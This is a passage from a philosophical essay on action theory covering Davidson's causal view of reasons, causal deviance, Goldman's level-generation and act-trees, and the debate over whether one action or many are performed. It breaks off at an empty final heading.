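Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes have to explain this difference differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* describes an answer from Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon, who think that we explain actions by their goals. Mary eats asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. This seems right about Mary, but if the poisoner would have killed Charles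 for either reason alone, then what he would have done without one of them does not tell us which he acted on.

Melden objected that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas wanting to signal is logically connected with signalling. Davidson replies that logical connections depend on how we describe events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true if the fire had a cause, but the cause and the fire are still two events.

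Davidson gives a similar reply to the objection that causes require laws and that no strict laws connect wants with actions. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. There may be a law that covers both events under other descriptions, perhaps those of physics, and Davidson thinks the same is true of reasons and actions. So he needs the idea that one event has many descriptions to defend his view that reasons cause actions, as well as his view of how many things the man at the switch did.

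### When reasons cause the right thing in the wrong way

Davidson saw that what an agent does isn't intentional merely because he had reasons to do it and they caused him to do it. In "Freedom to Act" (1973) he imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief favoured loosening his hold, and they caused him to loosen it, but he didn't do it intentionally.

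Philosophers call this problem causal deviance. It can also arise after the agent has acted. In an example that Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Unlike the climber, the gunman certainly acted, since he fired intentionally. By the accordion effect he may even have killed his victim, but he did not kill him intentionally.

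One way to deal with the case of the pigs is to require that events go roughly according to the agent's plan. David Armstrong suggested that the steps leading to the death must match the steps in the killer's reasoning. The killer expected to pull the trigger, fire the gun and send a bullet into the victim, and his reasoning did not include pigs. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser also require that events roughly follow the agent's plan. The word "roughly" is hard to drop, because hardly anything goes exactly as planned. But if the bullet had bounced off a lamp post and then killed the victim, it is unclear whether events would have gone roughly according to plan. Davidson was not sure whether this difficulty could be overcome. He was more worried about the case of the climber, where the problem arises between the reasons and the movement.

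Mele has proposed that forming an intention must be the proximate cause of the action, with nothing in between. The climber never decided to let go, so his loosening grip does not meet this condition. It would also not meet the condition if he had decided to let go and the decision had horrified him so much that his hand slipped, because the horror would have come in between. But nerve signals and muscle contractions come between an intention and any ordinary movement of the hand. Anyone who uses this condition has to explain why these are allowed and the horror is not.

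Harry Frankfurt thought that what matters is whether the agent is guiding the movement while it happens, and that it is a mistake to look only at what comes before. Other philosophers, including Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop, require that the movement respond to new information. Someone letting go on purpose would have adjusted if the rope had been stickier, or if he had noticed that a safety latch fastened it to his hips. The climber's trembling hand would have slipped in the same way in either case.

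This seems to me the most promising repair, because the climber's trouble is that he has lost control of his hand. But a causal theorist still has to explain what guiding a movement is without defining it as moving intentionally. In *Bending it Like Beckham*, Schlosser starts by assuming that mental states have their effects because of their contents. The climber is a difficult case for this idea too, since it was the content of his thought that unnerved him.

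Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the reasons for it. In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil defends this "defeatism". Di Nucci (2013) goes further in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, arguing that we should stop trying to rescue causal theories and start from the idea that an agent controls what she does. This is a natural next step if guidance is what the climber lacks.

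But Davidson did not think his claim depended on solving the problem of causal deviance. We can know that a rock broke a window without being able to state the conditions under which rocks break windows. Similarly, he thought, we can know that people's reasons cause their actions without being able to define intentional action in terms of causes. Causal deviance is a much worse problem for philosophers who want such a definition.

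### A cause or the agent's own knowledge

Anscombe and Davidson agree that the man at the pump performs one action, and largely agree about which of its descriptions are intentional, but they disagree about why those descriptions are intentional. For Davidson, the man intentionally replenishes the water supply because a desire and a belief of his caused his arm to move, and caused it in the right way. For Anscombe, he does so because he understands his own movements as replenishing the water supply. In Paul's terms, Davidson treats thought as the efficient cause of action, which brings the action about, whereas Anscombe's followers treat it as the formal cause, which makes the action the kind of thing it is.

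Davidson thinks that anyone who acts must know what she is doing under some description, though the man making carbon copies need not know that he is making ten. This is much weaker than Anscombe's claim that an agent knows what she is doing under every description under which it is intentional. Davidson also does not think that this knowledge is what makes her action intentional.

The climber seems easier for an Anscombean to explain, because he doesn't understand himself to be letting go for the sake of anything. But Paul argues that the Anscombean view has its own form of deviance. The hired man at the pump knows that he is poisoning the household, partly because he knows what he is pumping. An Anscombean has to explain why this isn't the kind of knowledge that makes the poisoning intentional, and she can't just say that the man's desire to poison them played no part in causing him to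 pump.

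## Goldman: many acts, each generated by a simpler one

Anscombe's man at the pump moves his arm, operates the pump, replenishes the water supply and poisons the inhabitants. Alvin Goldman thought that these were four acts, not one act with four descriptions. But they plainly belong together, in a way that his pumping and his whistling would not. Anscombe and Davidson can explain this by saying that they are the same action. The course notes *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004) point out that Goldman needs a different account of the connection, and that it can't be causation. He gave his account in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), and the rest of his theory of action depends on it.

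### Acts as instances of properties

Goldman thinks that to say John mowed his lawn is to say that John had a certain property at a certain time. He uses "property" more broadly than we usually do, since we mostly apply the word to lasting features, such as being six feet tall. *Actions and Other Events* (Pfeifer 1989) quotes his reply that buying a Jaguar can be true of John at a time just as owning one can. An act-type is a property of this kind, and an act-token is one agent's exemplifying it at one time. For Goldman, two act-tokens are therefore identical if and only if they have the same agent, property and time.

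Jaegwon Kim, who held a similar view of events in general, wrote each event as a triple of an object, a property and a time. The man's flipping the switch at six is then [the man, flipping the switch, six o'clock], and his turning on the light is [the man, turning on the light, six o'clock]. The triples differ in their second term, because flipping a switch and turning on a light must be different properties. People often do one without the other, for instance when the bulb has burned out.

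By the same reasoning, if John answers the telephone with a loud "hello", his saying "hello" and his saying "hello" loudly are two acts. Goldman, in *Action and Crime* (1994), tries to make this less strange by comparing acts with what metaphysicians call tropes. The whiteness of a particular sheet of paper is a trope. It belongs to that sheet alone and could not exist without it, unlike whiteness in general, which the sheet shares with snow. Goldman proposes that each trope is an instance of exactly one property. The sheet's squareness is an instance of being square but not of being four-sided, although anything square must have four sides. Likewise, John's saying "hello" loudly is an instance of saying "hello" loudly but not of saying "hello".

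A trope can still *have* many properties besides the one it is an instance of. If someone turned the paper red by dipping it in ink, the paper's redness has the property of having been caused by the dipping, but it is an instance only of redness. Similarly, an act can be clumsy, surprising, or the cause of an accident.

Some critics have said that acts divided so finely must be facts, not events. Goldman answers with an argument from Hugh McCann. John's singing the Marseillaise begins, goes on for a few minutes and ends, whereas the fact that he sang it does none of these. The argument seems right, and it matters because Goldman needs acts to be able to have causes and effects.

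But the comparison with tropes doesn't by itself show that there are many acts. Michael Moore, the legal philosopher to whom Goldman was replying, also accepts tropes, but he lets one trope be an instance of several properties. A single trope could then be both the flipping of the switch and the turning on of the light. Goldman calls this "a perfectly intelligible position". To get many acts, he therefore also needs the rule that each trope is an instance of only one property. Someone who believes that there was only one act has no reason to accept this rule unless Goldman can show that the acts differ. His main argument is that they have different causes and effects.

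### What it takes for one act to generate another

Goldman calls the connection between the acts level-generation. He takes the idea from ordinary talk of doing one thing *by* doing another, or *in* doing another, and he thinks that anyone who has heard a few examples can find more. Like the by-relation, level-generation holds in only one direction and is transitive.

He also offered a general definition, which Löbner (2018), in *Cascades. Goldman's level-generation, multilevel categorization of action, and verb semantics*, sets out in full. In slightly simpler words, act A generates act B if and only if:

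- one agent performs both, and they are different acts on different levels;
- neither act comes after the other or is a stage of it, and the agent does not do one while *also* doing the other;
- there are circumstances that, together with A, guarantee B, though neither A nor the circumstances would guarantee it alone;
- the agent would not have done B if he had not done A;
- if those circumstances had been absent, he would not have done B even though he did A.

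The man who flips the switch meets all of these conditions. The switch is connected to a working bulb, and there is power in the wires. In these circumstances, his flipping the switch guarantees that he turns on the light, but it would not if the power were off. We don't say that he flipped the switch and *then* turned on the light, or that he turned on the light while also flipping the switch.

Goldman uses levels to handle a special case. Suppose someone hits the tallest man in the room, who is also the wealthiest. Goldman counts two acts here, but the agent did neither by doing the other. He therefore places them on the same level. Any act that generates one also generates the other, and both generate the same further acts.

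Critics including Bennett, Castañeda and McCann found pairs of acts that fit the definition although nobody would say that the agent did one by doing the other. The definition also seems to leave out pairs that it should include. Suppose that two switches work the same light, and that the man flips the left one but would otherwise have flipped the right one at the same moment. If he had not flipped the left switch, he would still have turned on the light, so the fourth condition fails. Yet he did turn on the light by flipping the left switch. Goldman cannot easily reply that using the right switch would have been a different act of turning on the light, since it would have had the same agent, property and time.

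Goldman later conceded that his account of generation may have had some flaws, but he still believed that there was a relation to analyse. He had written in 1970 that the intuitive idea should not stand or fall with any particular analysis of it. Davidson says much the same about reasons and causes. The reply is fair up to a point in both cases, since we could recognise chairs long before anyone tried to define "chair". But flaws in the analysis matter more when Goldman uses generation to define other things, as he does with action itself.

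### Four kinds of generation

Goldman sorts the cases by how the two acts are connected. In *causal generation*, act A generates act B only if A causes some event and B consists in the agent's causing that event. For example, the man's flipping the switch causes the light to go on, and his turning on the light consists in his causing it to go on. The event can also be something's failing to happen, as when someone closes a door and prevents a fly from entering the house, whether or not he noticed the fly.

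In *conventional generation*, a rule connects the two acts. A chess player moves his queen to a certain square, and the rules of chess, together with the positions of the other pieces, make this a checkmate. Similarly, a driver signals a turn by raising his arm. Goldman includes moral rules, so someone who breaks a promise may be doing what he ought not to do. *Act individuation and basic acts* raises a doubt about whether a rule is always enough. Waving at someone in the street usually counts as greeting her, but perhaps not if you are making fun of the way she waves. In such cases, what the act counts as seems to depend on the agent's intention as well as the rule.

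In *simple generation*, the first act and its circumstances are enough to generate the second, without an effect or a rule. If Jim has jumped 15 feet and John then jumps 18, John outjumps Jim. Sometimes the relevant circumstance is in the agent's mind. A man who dangles a line in the water is fishing if he hopes to catch fish, and a woman who asserts something is lying if, among other things, she believes it to be false. Since a rule is also a kind of circumstance, we could treat conventional generation as a special case of simple generation, though Goldman lists them separately.

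In *augmentation generation*, we add a detail to the description of one act and get another act. A woman's running generates her running at eight miles an hour, or her running fast. The added detail may be something else the agent is doing at the same time. For example, a basketball player who shoots while jumping thereby makes a jump shot.

Goldman was not sure that augmentation belonged with the other kinds of generation, and it does look different. Nobody runs fast *by* running. Also, anyone who runs fast must be running, whereas someone can turn on a light without flipping a switch, perhaps by telling a machine to do it. Löbner therefore treats augmentation as a separate relation, but he keeps it because the added detail may explain the next act. If the woman wins a race, it is because she ran fast, not just because she ran.

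Monroe Beardsley found the four kinds of generation useful, but in *Actions and Events* (1975) he held that only causal generation gives us a distinct act. On his view, the man who turns on the light by flipping the switch would perform two acts, while the chess player who checkmates his opponent by moving his queen would perform one.

### Why causal generation is not causation

Every case of causal generation also involves causation, so the two are easy to confuse. Suppose Amy wakes her baby by turning on a light. Her turning on the light *causes* the baby's waking up, which happens to the baby, and *generates* her waking the baby, which is an act of Amy's. Goldman complained that Arthur Danto had confused the two in his definition of basic action.

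Generation differs from causation. When Amy wakes the baby by turning on the light, turning on the light does not ordinarily cause her to wake him, because she has nothing more to do once the light is on. It would cause her to wake him if, say, the light reminded her that it was time for his feed and she went to shake him. Davidson made the same point about the queen who poisons the king. Goldman agrees that the movement of her hand does not cause the killing, but he denies that the two must therefore be identical.

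The difference also affects what we can say about time. If a man shoots George and George dies the next day, there is a delay between the shooting and the death, but no similar delay between the shooting and the killing. There would be one if the man had shot George and later gone back to kill him. Goldman's definition requires only that neither act be subsequent to the other, and in his book he deliberately said little about exactly how long a killing lasts.

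Pfeifer, who defends Davidson's way of counting acts, thinks that causal generation undermines itself. If killing George consists in causing his death, and pulling the trigger caused his death, it is hard to see how the killing differs from pulling the trigger. Goldman would reply that causing a death and pulling a trigger are different properties, so an instance of one is not an instance of the other. This reply is consistent, but it again relies on giving each act only one property. Someone who rejects that rule will agree with Pfeifer and think that Goldman has described a single act twice.

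### Drawing the tree

Goldman represents acts by circles and generation by the lines between them, with the simplest act at the bottom. His chess example concerns a player named Jasper. Jasper moves his hand, thereby moves his queen to king-knight-seven (the name of a square in an older notation), thereby checkmates his opponent, and thereby gives his opponent a heart attack. With one extra step, to show where the augmentation comes in, the act-tree looks like this:

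```
gives his opponent a heart attack
   |  causal
checkmates his opponent
   |  conventional
moves his queen to king-knight-seven
   |  augmentation
moves his queen
   |  causal
moves his hand
```

We could leave out the extra step, since generation is transitive, or we could add more. For example, Jasper moves his queen by pushing on it, and he pushes on it by moving his hand. A tree contains only the acts that someone thought worth mentioning. Leaving out most of the possible steps does not make a tree any worse, though McCann saw their unlimited number as a problem for Goldman.

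This example doesn't branch, but many do. In another of Goldman's cases, a man declines the nomination for vice-president by shaking his head. By declining, he disappoints his followers and breaks a long-standing tradition, and he does neither by doing the other. He also upsets his glasses by shaking his head. This act branches off near the bottom of the tree, because his glasses would have slipped even if the gesture had meant nothing.

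Anscombe's example of the man at the pump branches too. Here is one way of drawing it:

```
commits murder
   |  conventional
poisons the inhabitants
   |  causal
replenishes the supply with poisoned water
   |  augmentation
replenishes the water supply       beats out a rhythm
   |  causal                          |  causal
   +----------------------------------+
   |
operates the pump                  casts a shadow on the rockery
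   |  causal                          |  causal
   +----------------------------------+
   |
moves his arm up and down
```

Moving his arm makes the handle go up and down, which makes the pump work, which fills the cistern. These links are causal. His movements did not cause the water to be poisoned, so that circumstance enters by augmentation. He then poisons the inhabitants through the water's effect on them. The top link is a legal one, assuming that he knows what he is doing and that the inhabitants die.

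Anscombe's series from A to D runs up the left-hand side of this drawing, with an extra step for the poison. Goldman can explain each step by the same circumstances as Anscombe, but he says that moving the arm generates operating the pump, while she says that moving the arm *is* operating the pump.

If the man whistles as he pumps, the whistling goes on a separate tree and may generate higher acts of its own, such as annoying the gardener. But Goldman's treatment of the jump shot means that two trees can join further up. The man's pumping and his whistling together generate his pumping while whistling. The diagram then has two roots, so "act-tree" is a slightly misleading name for it.

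### What lies at the root

The act at the bottom of each tree is basic, meaning that the agent does not perform it by performing another. To define basic acts, Goldman first defines basic act-types, which a person can perform at will without knowing how to bring them about. More exactly, an act-type is basic for someone at a time if, given that she were in standard condition for it, she would perform it as a result of wanting to, and if this does not depend on her knowing what would cause or generate it. She may know that her want would have this effect, but she needs no further knowledge of that sort.

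Goldman's examples of basic acts include extending an arm, shrugging a shoulder and wrinkling the nose. Most people can do these things when they want to, although they cannot explain how. According to *Act individuation and basic acts*, imagining a green field is also a basic act, so basic acts need not be bodily movements. Proving Pythagoras's theorem is not a basic act. A mathematician can do it when she wants to, but only because she knows that writing down certain lines and formulas amounts to a proof.

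The definition is relative to a person and a time. Some people can wiggle their ears at will, so for them this is a basic act-type, while others can do it only with their fingers. The clause about standard condition covers temporary obstacles. If someone's arm is strapped to a chair, raising it can still be a basic act-type for her, since she would raise it if she wanted to and the strap were not there.

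Goldman defines basic act-tokens separately from basic act-types, because a person can perform an act of a basic type by doing something else. Suppose a woman's right arm is tired, and she lifts it with her left. Raising her right arm is a basic act-type for her, since she could have raised it directly, but this time she raised it by moving her left arm. An act-token is basic if it is an instance of a basic act-type, it is intentional, and no other intentional act of a basic type generates it. Her raising her right arm meets the first two conditions, but her moving her left arm generates it, so only the movement of her left arm is basic.

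*Act individuation and basic acts* asks why we shouldn't drop basic act-types and define a basic act as an intentional act that no other intentional act generates, but it doesn't find a clear answer. One reason to keep them may be that we can use them to say what a person is *able* to do, including things she isn't doing at the moment. Goldman (1970) uses basic and non-basic acts to define ability as well as intentional action.

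The same notes raise a more serious difficulty. If Goldman wants to explain intentional action in terms of basic acts, his definition of a basic act shouldn't use the word "intentional". He could say instead that the agent's want caused the act, but then he would have to deal with causal deviance, since a want also caused Davidson's climber to loosen his grip. In *Ways and Means*, Annette Baier rejected the whole idea of analysing action into basic constituents of this kind.

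### Is everything on the tree an act?

Davidson counts alerting the prowler as an action because it was intentional under another description. Goldman can't use this explanation because he treats the alerting as a separate act. He counts it as an action because it belongs to a tree with an intentional act at its root. His recursive definition of action starts with basic acts, then adds the acts they generate, the acts those generate, and so on up the tree.

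This account is neat, but it depends heavily on the definition of generation. Goldman records a criticism by Michael Bratman that generation does not distinguish performing an action from undergoing a change as a result of one. If someone dives into a lake, her diving in guarantees that she gets wet, given that there is water in the lake, and she would have stayed dry if she hadn't dived. But getting wet is something that happens to her. Replying that generation holds only between acts doesn't help if we are supposed to use generation to identify the acts.

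Steven Davis also tried to find cases that meet Goldman's conditions even though what the agent generates is intuitively not an action. A reply to Davis dismissed his cases as straw men but offered others of the same general kind. In these, an agent performs a basic act because he wants a certain result, but stops wanting it before it happens. According to the reply, what he has generated is then not properly an action of his.

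This is hard to believe in ordinary cases. A man might post a cruel letter to his brother, regret it that evening, and spend two days hoping the post will lose it. If the letter arrives, he has hurt his brother, and it would be a poor excuse to say that he no longer wanted to. He still wanted to when he posted the letter, which was all he had to do to cause the hurt. The case would be different if he had changed his mind with the letter halfway into the box and it had slipped from his fingers. But then it is doubtful whether he posted it at all, so the problem is at the root of the tree rather than higher up. Bratman's objection seems stronger because it works even when the agent's wants don't change.

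### Action plans

An act-tree by itself doesn't show which acts were intentional, because an intentional act can generate an unintentional one. *Act individuation and basic acts* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and, because the wiring is faulty, sets the house on fire. His flipping the switch was intentional, but it generated his setting the house on fire, which was not.

The agent's action plan settles the matter. The plan consists of a want to perform some act and beliefs about which simpler acts would generate it. The man in Davidson's example wants to turn on the light. He believes that he would turn it on by flipping the switch, and that he would flip the switch by moving his finger. These beliefs sketch an act-tree, which he works out from the top down, starting with what he wants and ending with something he can just do. His want and beliefs then cause him to move his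 finger, which generates the other acts from the bottom up. Anscombe had noticed both of these directions.

An act on the tree is intentional if the agent's plan included it, either as what he wanted to do or as a way of doing it, and if the plan led to it more or less as he expected. He wants to move his finger only because he believes that this will generate something else he wants.

A plan can consist of a want without any beliefs about generation. Someone whose hand is stiff, for example, may move it just to move it. He needs no such beliefs to do this, because moving a hand is a basic act-type. Jasper makes a similar movement, but his intention is much more complex. He intends to checkmate his opponent by moving his queen to king-knight-seven, and to move his queen by moving his hand. Someone who watched only the two hands might see no difference.

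Suppose a beginner reaches Jasper's position and makes the same move because she likes to see her queen far up the board, without noticing that it is checkmate. She performs acts of the same types as Jasper, including checkmating her opponent, since the rules of chess don't require a player to notice that she has won. But her plan went no further than moving her queen to that square, so she did that intentionally and checkmated her opponent by accident.

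Jasper's plan ended at the checkmate. He gave his opponent a heart attack unintentionally, because doing so was neither something he wanted nor part of how he meant to win. If he had known about his opponent's weak heart and played the same move in the hope of killing him, giving him the heart attack would have been at the top of his plan, and he would have done it intentionally.

Goldman's definition sorts the branches at the pump in the same way, by whether they are in the man's plan. Casting the shadow on the rockery is not in it. Beating out the rhythm would be if he had decided to do it for fun, and he would then be aiming at two acts on different branches of the tree. The hired man doesn't want to poison the inhabitants, and poisoning them is not his way of doing his job, so it is not in his plan. Anscombe's question "Why?" gives the same result.

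An act can appear both in the agent's plan and on the act-tree without being intentional. Davidson's gunman planned to kill his victim and did so, but he did it by stampeding the pigs, which wasn't in his plan. Goldman therefore also requires that things go more or less as the agent expected. We can see what a match would be by comparing the planned act-tree with the actual one, but this doesn't settle how close the match has to be.

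A plan also shouldn't have to include the belief that one act *will* generate another, because then Davidson's man with the carbon copies could not make ten of them intentionally. Goldman does better to let a plan include the belief that one act has some chance of generating another.

Since each act on the tree is simply intentional or not, Goldman can apparently do without the phrase "intentional under a description". Hamlet's killing the man behind the arras and his killing Polonius are two acts on the same level, like hitting the tallest man and hitting the wealthiest man, and only one of them was in his plan. But if John's wife is also Trudy's mother, his kissing his wife and his kissing Trudy's mother seem to be two kisses, when there was only one. To avoid this, Goldman suggested in 1994 following Kim, who counts the acts as the same if they involve the same people, however we describe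 them.

John then performs only one kiss, but Hamlet also performs only one killing, and we again have to ask whether that killing was intentional. Goldman could say that Hamlet's plan represented the victim in only one of these ways. This is a good answer, but very close to Anscombe's. Goldman can keep his many acts and still need descriptions, at least for the people and things the acts involve.

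### What others have done with the trees

Philosophers argued about Goldman's way of counting acts more than they used his trees, but the trees have proved useful even to people who don't accept his way of counting. Holly Smith used them to study how acts get their moral status. Uttering a sentence is not in itself wrong, but if the utterance generates a lie, it may inherit the lie's wrongness. The speaker may also frighten away a mosquito with her breath. That act is on a different branch of the same tree and inherits nothing from the lie.

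Löbner names the psychologist Herbert Clark's theory of "action ladders" as the only elaborate later development of the idea. Someone who calls a lift presses her finger against a button, and thereby pushes it in, activates it and summons the lift, with each act depending on the one before. Clark was mainly interested in conversation, where speaker and listener have to complete each step together. The listener can't understand a question without hearing the words, and can't hear the words without paying attention. A sensible answer is therefore evidence that the earlier steps succeeded.

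The linguist Löbner applies Goldman's trees, which he calls "cascades", to the meanings of verbs. He argues that most action verbs describe acts well above the basic ones at the bottom. For example, almost any movement can be a way of helping somebody. "Write" covers several levels at once, from moving a pen to producing a text. This would explain why we can describe someone's day in ordinary English without mentioning any basic acts, and why we would learn almost nothing about what she did from a list of her bodily movements.

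He also separates two relations that Goldman had treated together. If a director makes a mistake *in* casting a certain actor, the casting is the mistake. But if a health campaign reduces infections *by* giving people the facts, giving them the facts is not yet a reduction in infections. The distinction resembles Beardsley's, since the cases with "by" are often causal. It suggests that "one act, two descriptions" sounds most natural where the higher act needs no further effect.

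Löbner thinks his approach can reconcile the two camps. In his view, there is one doing in the world, and the many acts belong to the way we think about it. He can quote Goldman in support, because in 1979 Goldman described the conceptual scheme behind level-generation as a psychological structure, or the manifestation of one. But Davidson could accept nearly all of this, since he never denied that we have many concepts for what the man at the switch did. In 1994 Goldman still made the stronger claim that the acts themselves are distinct and have different causes and effects.

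## Is it one action or many?

Goldman's main argument for many acts relies on Leibniz's law, which both sides accept. If the man's flipping the switch and his turning on the light are the same act, then whatever is true of one must be true of the other. If the flipping has a cause, an effect or a date that the turning on lacks, there were two acts. Goldman lists six kinds of apparent difference, including differences in effects, causes and time. Another is that the man turns on the light by flipping the switch, but doesn't flip the switch by turning on the light. Anyone who believes there was one action has to show that these differences are only apparent.

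### Different effects and causes

Ned plays the piano while Dolly and Molly are in separate rooms. His playing puts Dolly to sleep and wakes Molly up. On Davidson's view, Ned's playing the piano, his putting Dolly to sleep and his waking Molly up are the same action. Goldman argues that, if so, Ned's putting Dolly to sleep woke Molly up. This sounds false, because Dolly's falling asleep had nothing to do with Molly's waking.

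Michael Moore thinks such sentences are true but odd. It would also be odd to say that the most discussed event of the decade, a great flood, caused more discussion than any other event, because the first half already implies the second. Goldman answers that this explains the oddness only of sentences that repeat themselves, and "putting Dolly to sleep" gives no information about Molly. He adds that Moore can't show that the sentence is true by assuming there was only one act, since that is the point in dispute.

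But sentences can sound odd for reasons other than repetition. If a friend says, "The man who ruined my wedding has mended my car," we look for a connection between the wedding and the car. Even if there is none, the sentence is true if the same man did both. We look for a connection in the same way when we hear that Ned's putting Dolly to sleep woke Molly. So the oddity of that sentence is only weak evidence that it is false.

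Goldman's argument from causes concerns John, who is tense after quarrelling with his wife and answers the telephone with a loud "hello". His tension partly caused his saying "hello" loudly, but it did not cause his saying "hello", since he would have said it anyway. Goldman borrows a similar example from Fred Dretske, in which a driver's tug on the steering wheel makes the car move in a certain direction, his heavy foot makes it move at 63 miles an hour, and the potholes make it jolt.

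Anscombe suggested in 1969 that "causes" creates an intensional context. If so, John's tension can cause his greeting under one description and not under another, and we can't infer that there were two greetings. *Act individuation and basic acts* doubts that causal claims typically work like this. Davidson can't easily accept Anscombe's suggestion either, because his defense of reasons as causes relies on the claim that one event causes another however we describe them. He can say instead that John's tension explains why the greeting was *loud*. The tension then explains a fact about a single greeting, just as the tug explains a fact about a single movement of the car.

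The reply from intensional contexts works better for some of the other differences. Suppose a man shoots at Smith and misses, but Smith dies of a heart attack. Smith's weak heart made it possible for the man to kill him, but it didn't make it possible for the man to pull the trigger. Claims about what is possible or necessary are standard examples of intensional contexts. Aristotle was necessarily Aristotle, but the teacher of Alexander the Great might have been someone else. This doesn't show that Aristotle was not Alexander's teacher.

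Goldman also gives a moral example, in which someone repays a debt in silver dollars because he knows that his creditor likes them. Repaying the money is his duty, but repaying it in silver dollars is more than duty requires. Someone who thinks there is only one action can say that the payment is a duty under one description and a kindness under another, just as an action can be intentional under one description and not under another.

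### When did the queen kill the king?

Suppose that the king dies in hospital three days after Davidson's queen pours poison into his ear. If her killing him was the same action as her pouring the poison, then the killing was over before he reached the hospital, and she had killed him while he was still alive. Davidson accepted consequences of this kind, writing that Hamlet, in killing Claudius, avenges his own murder, which he could not do unless he had already been murdered. Judith Jarvis Thomson was reluctant to accept that Hamlet fought a sword-fight after he had been murdered.

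Thomson's 1971 paper made this puzzle famous as the problem of the time of a killing. On the view philosophers associate with her, the killing lasts from the pouring to the king's death. But if the queen dies a minute after pouring the poison, she seems to go on killing the king for nearly three days after her own death.

Counting many acts does not solve the problem of dating the killing. Goldman's acts have dates too, so he must also say when the queen exemplified the property of killing the king. If it was when she poured the poison, he shares Davidson's difficulty, and if it was over the whole three days, he shares Thomson's. The example is evidence against the one-action view only if we already have a reason to date the killing later than the pouring.

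Anscombe thought that careful wording would remove the difficulty. It sounds absurd to say that a man married his widow, but many men have, because the women they married later became their widows. Jonathan Bennett (1973) develops a similar idea in *Shooting, Killing, and Dying*. A shoots B in a duel at dawn, and B dies of the wound at dusk. Bennett says that A did one thing to B, which was a shooting at dawn and *became* a killing at dusk. On this view, the action was over by noon but was not yet a killing.

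On Bennett's view, an action can become a killing after it is over, because whether it is a killing depends on what later happens to the victim. He points out that a man may likewise become notorious after his death, because notoriety depends on other people. Wagner's mother gave birth to the composer of *Parsifal* in 1813, but nobody could have truly described the birth that way until he composed the opera decades later. The law also seems to treat killings as Bennett does. If A is charged with assaulting B and B then dies, the charge becomes homicide, although A has done nothing more.

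Bennett therefore denies that the queen *has killed* the king while he is still alive. But once the king is dead, Bennett lets us say that the killing took place three days before he died, provided that nobody takes this to mean that he was dead by then. This still sounds strange, but no stranger than saying that the composer of *Parsifal* was once a baby who had composed nothing.

Perhaps we can't date a killing precisely. *When Did the Killing Occur?* defends the view that we can date killings, but less precisely than shootings. If the queen poured the poison on Monday and the king died on Thursday, "that week" is a good answer to when she killed him, and problems arise only if we ask for the hour. *The vague time of a killing* attributes the vagueness to the phrase "the killing". Several events fit the definition of "to kill", and the definition doesn't determine which of them we mean.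 If this is right, it may also be unsettled whether the killing is the same event as the pouring, so neither side can use the killing's date to win the argument.

### The direction of "by"

The queen killed the king by pouring the poison, but she did not pour the poison by killing the king. Nor did she pour the poison by pouring the poison. Anyone who holds that the pouring and the killing are one action must explain how the "by" relation can hold in only one direction.

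A simple answer is that "by" connects things people do, in Hornsby's sense, and not their particular actions. Pouring poison and killing someone are different things to do, even if the queen did both in a single action. Similarly, a man can be an uncle by being the brother of a child's mother. He is not her brother by being an uncle, but the uncle and the brother are still the same man.

The linguistic study *By* gives a more detailed answer. When a ship signals surrender by lowering its flag, "lowering the flag" describes an event, but "signalling surrender" doesn't describe one until we add the method. Some verbs show this clearly. If we read that a group of MPs met in 1563 to discuss the queen's marriage and that "she reacted", the sentence sounds incomplete until we add "by sending their leaders to the Tower". The event at sea then has two descriptions, "lowering the flag" and "signalling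 surrender by lowering the flag". We can't say that the ship lowered its flag by signalling surrender, because "signalling surrender" is the phrase that needs a method to complete it.

This keeps the idea of one event with two descriptions, but changes what the descriptions are. Anscombe would have said that "signalling surrender" was already a description of the action. It also seems odd to call "she killed the king" incomplete, since we understand it without knowing how she did it. The study allows a listener to supply an unstated method, but here the listener seems to need only "somehow or other". The simple answer avoids this difficulty.

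### Three pumpings where there was one

Anscombe complained that people who count many acts make the same mistake as someone who thinks that the author of *David Copperfield* and the author of *Bleak House* are two men, when both were Dickens. The comparison shows that different descriptions need not describe different things, but Goldman can accept that. He counts many acts because they seem to differ in their causes and effects, whereas the supposed two authors do not differ at all.

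A more direct objection is that Goldman counts too many actions. Suppose Anscombe's man pumps water at noon while smiling. Pumping water, pumping water at noon and pumping water while smiling are three properties, so Goldman seems to have to count three pumpings. Moore makes the same objection by pointing out that if John kisses Mary tenderly on the cheek, he kisses her only once.

Goldman agrees that there was only one kissing. On his view, John also performed an act of kissing her tenderly and an act of kissing her on the cheek, but these are instances of other act-types, not of *kissing*. Goldman also denies that his view makes lazy people busy, as Moore had joked. Being busy depends on how much effort and attention someone puts in, and a person twiddling her thumbs puts in very little, however many acts we count.

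This gives the right number of kisses, but it is a strange way of getting it, since one would have thought that kissing someone tenderly was a way of kissing her. Davidson can explain easily why "John kissed Mary tenderly" implies "John kissed Mary". He thinks that sentences about actions say that there was an event with certain features. If Donald buttered the toast in the bathroom at midnight, then, in logical notation:

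∃x (x was a buttering & x was by Donald & x was of the toast & x was in the bathroom & x was at midnight)

The symbols "∃x" mean "there is something, x, such that". If all these clauses are true of one event, we can drop some and the rest will still be true of it. Goldman can reply that nobody can have the property of buttering toast in a bathroom without also having that of buttering toast. This is true, but he has to add it as a fact about these properties, whereas Davidson gets the inference from the ordinary logic of "and".

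The philosopher Bernard Katz raised a related difficulty in 1978. If the table in the room is brown, we can infer that the table in the room *is* the brown table. So if the man's pumping occurred at noon, we should be able to infer that his pumping is his pumping at noon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* notes that someone who holds the fine-grained view must reject this inference, and suggests that she can probably do no more than accept this drawback.

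Goldman has a partial reply. In a footnote he says that "John's tender kissing of Mary" refers to John's kissing of Mary and describes it as tender, while "John's kissing of Mary tenderly" refers to an act of a different type. He could then accept that the man's pumping is his *noontime pumping* and deny only that it is his *pumping at noon*. But it is hard to believe that moving the word "noon" changes which act we are referring to.

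### Larger acts and mixed rules

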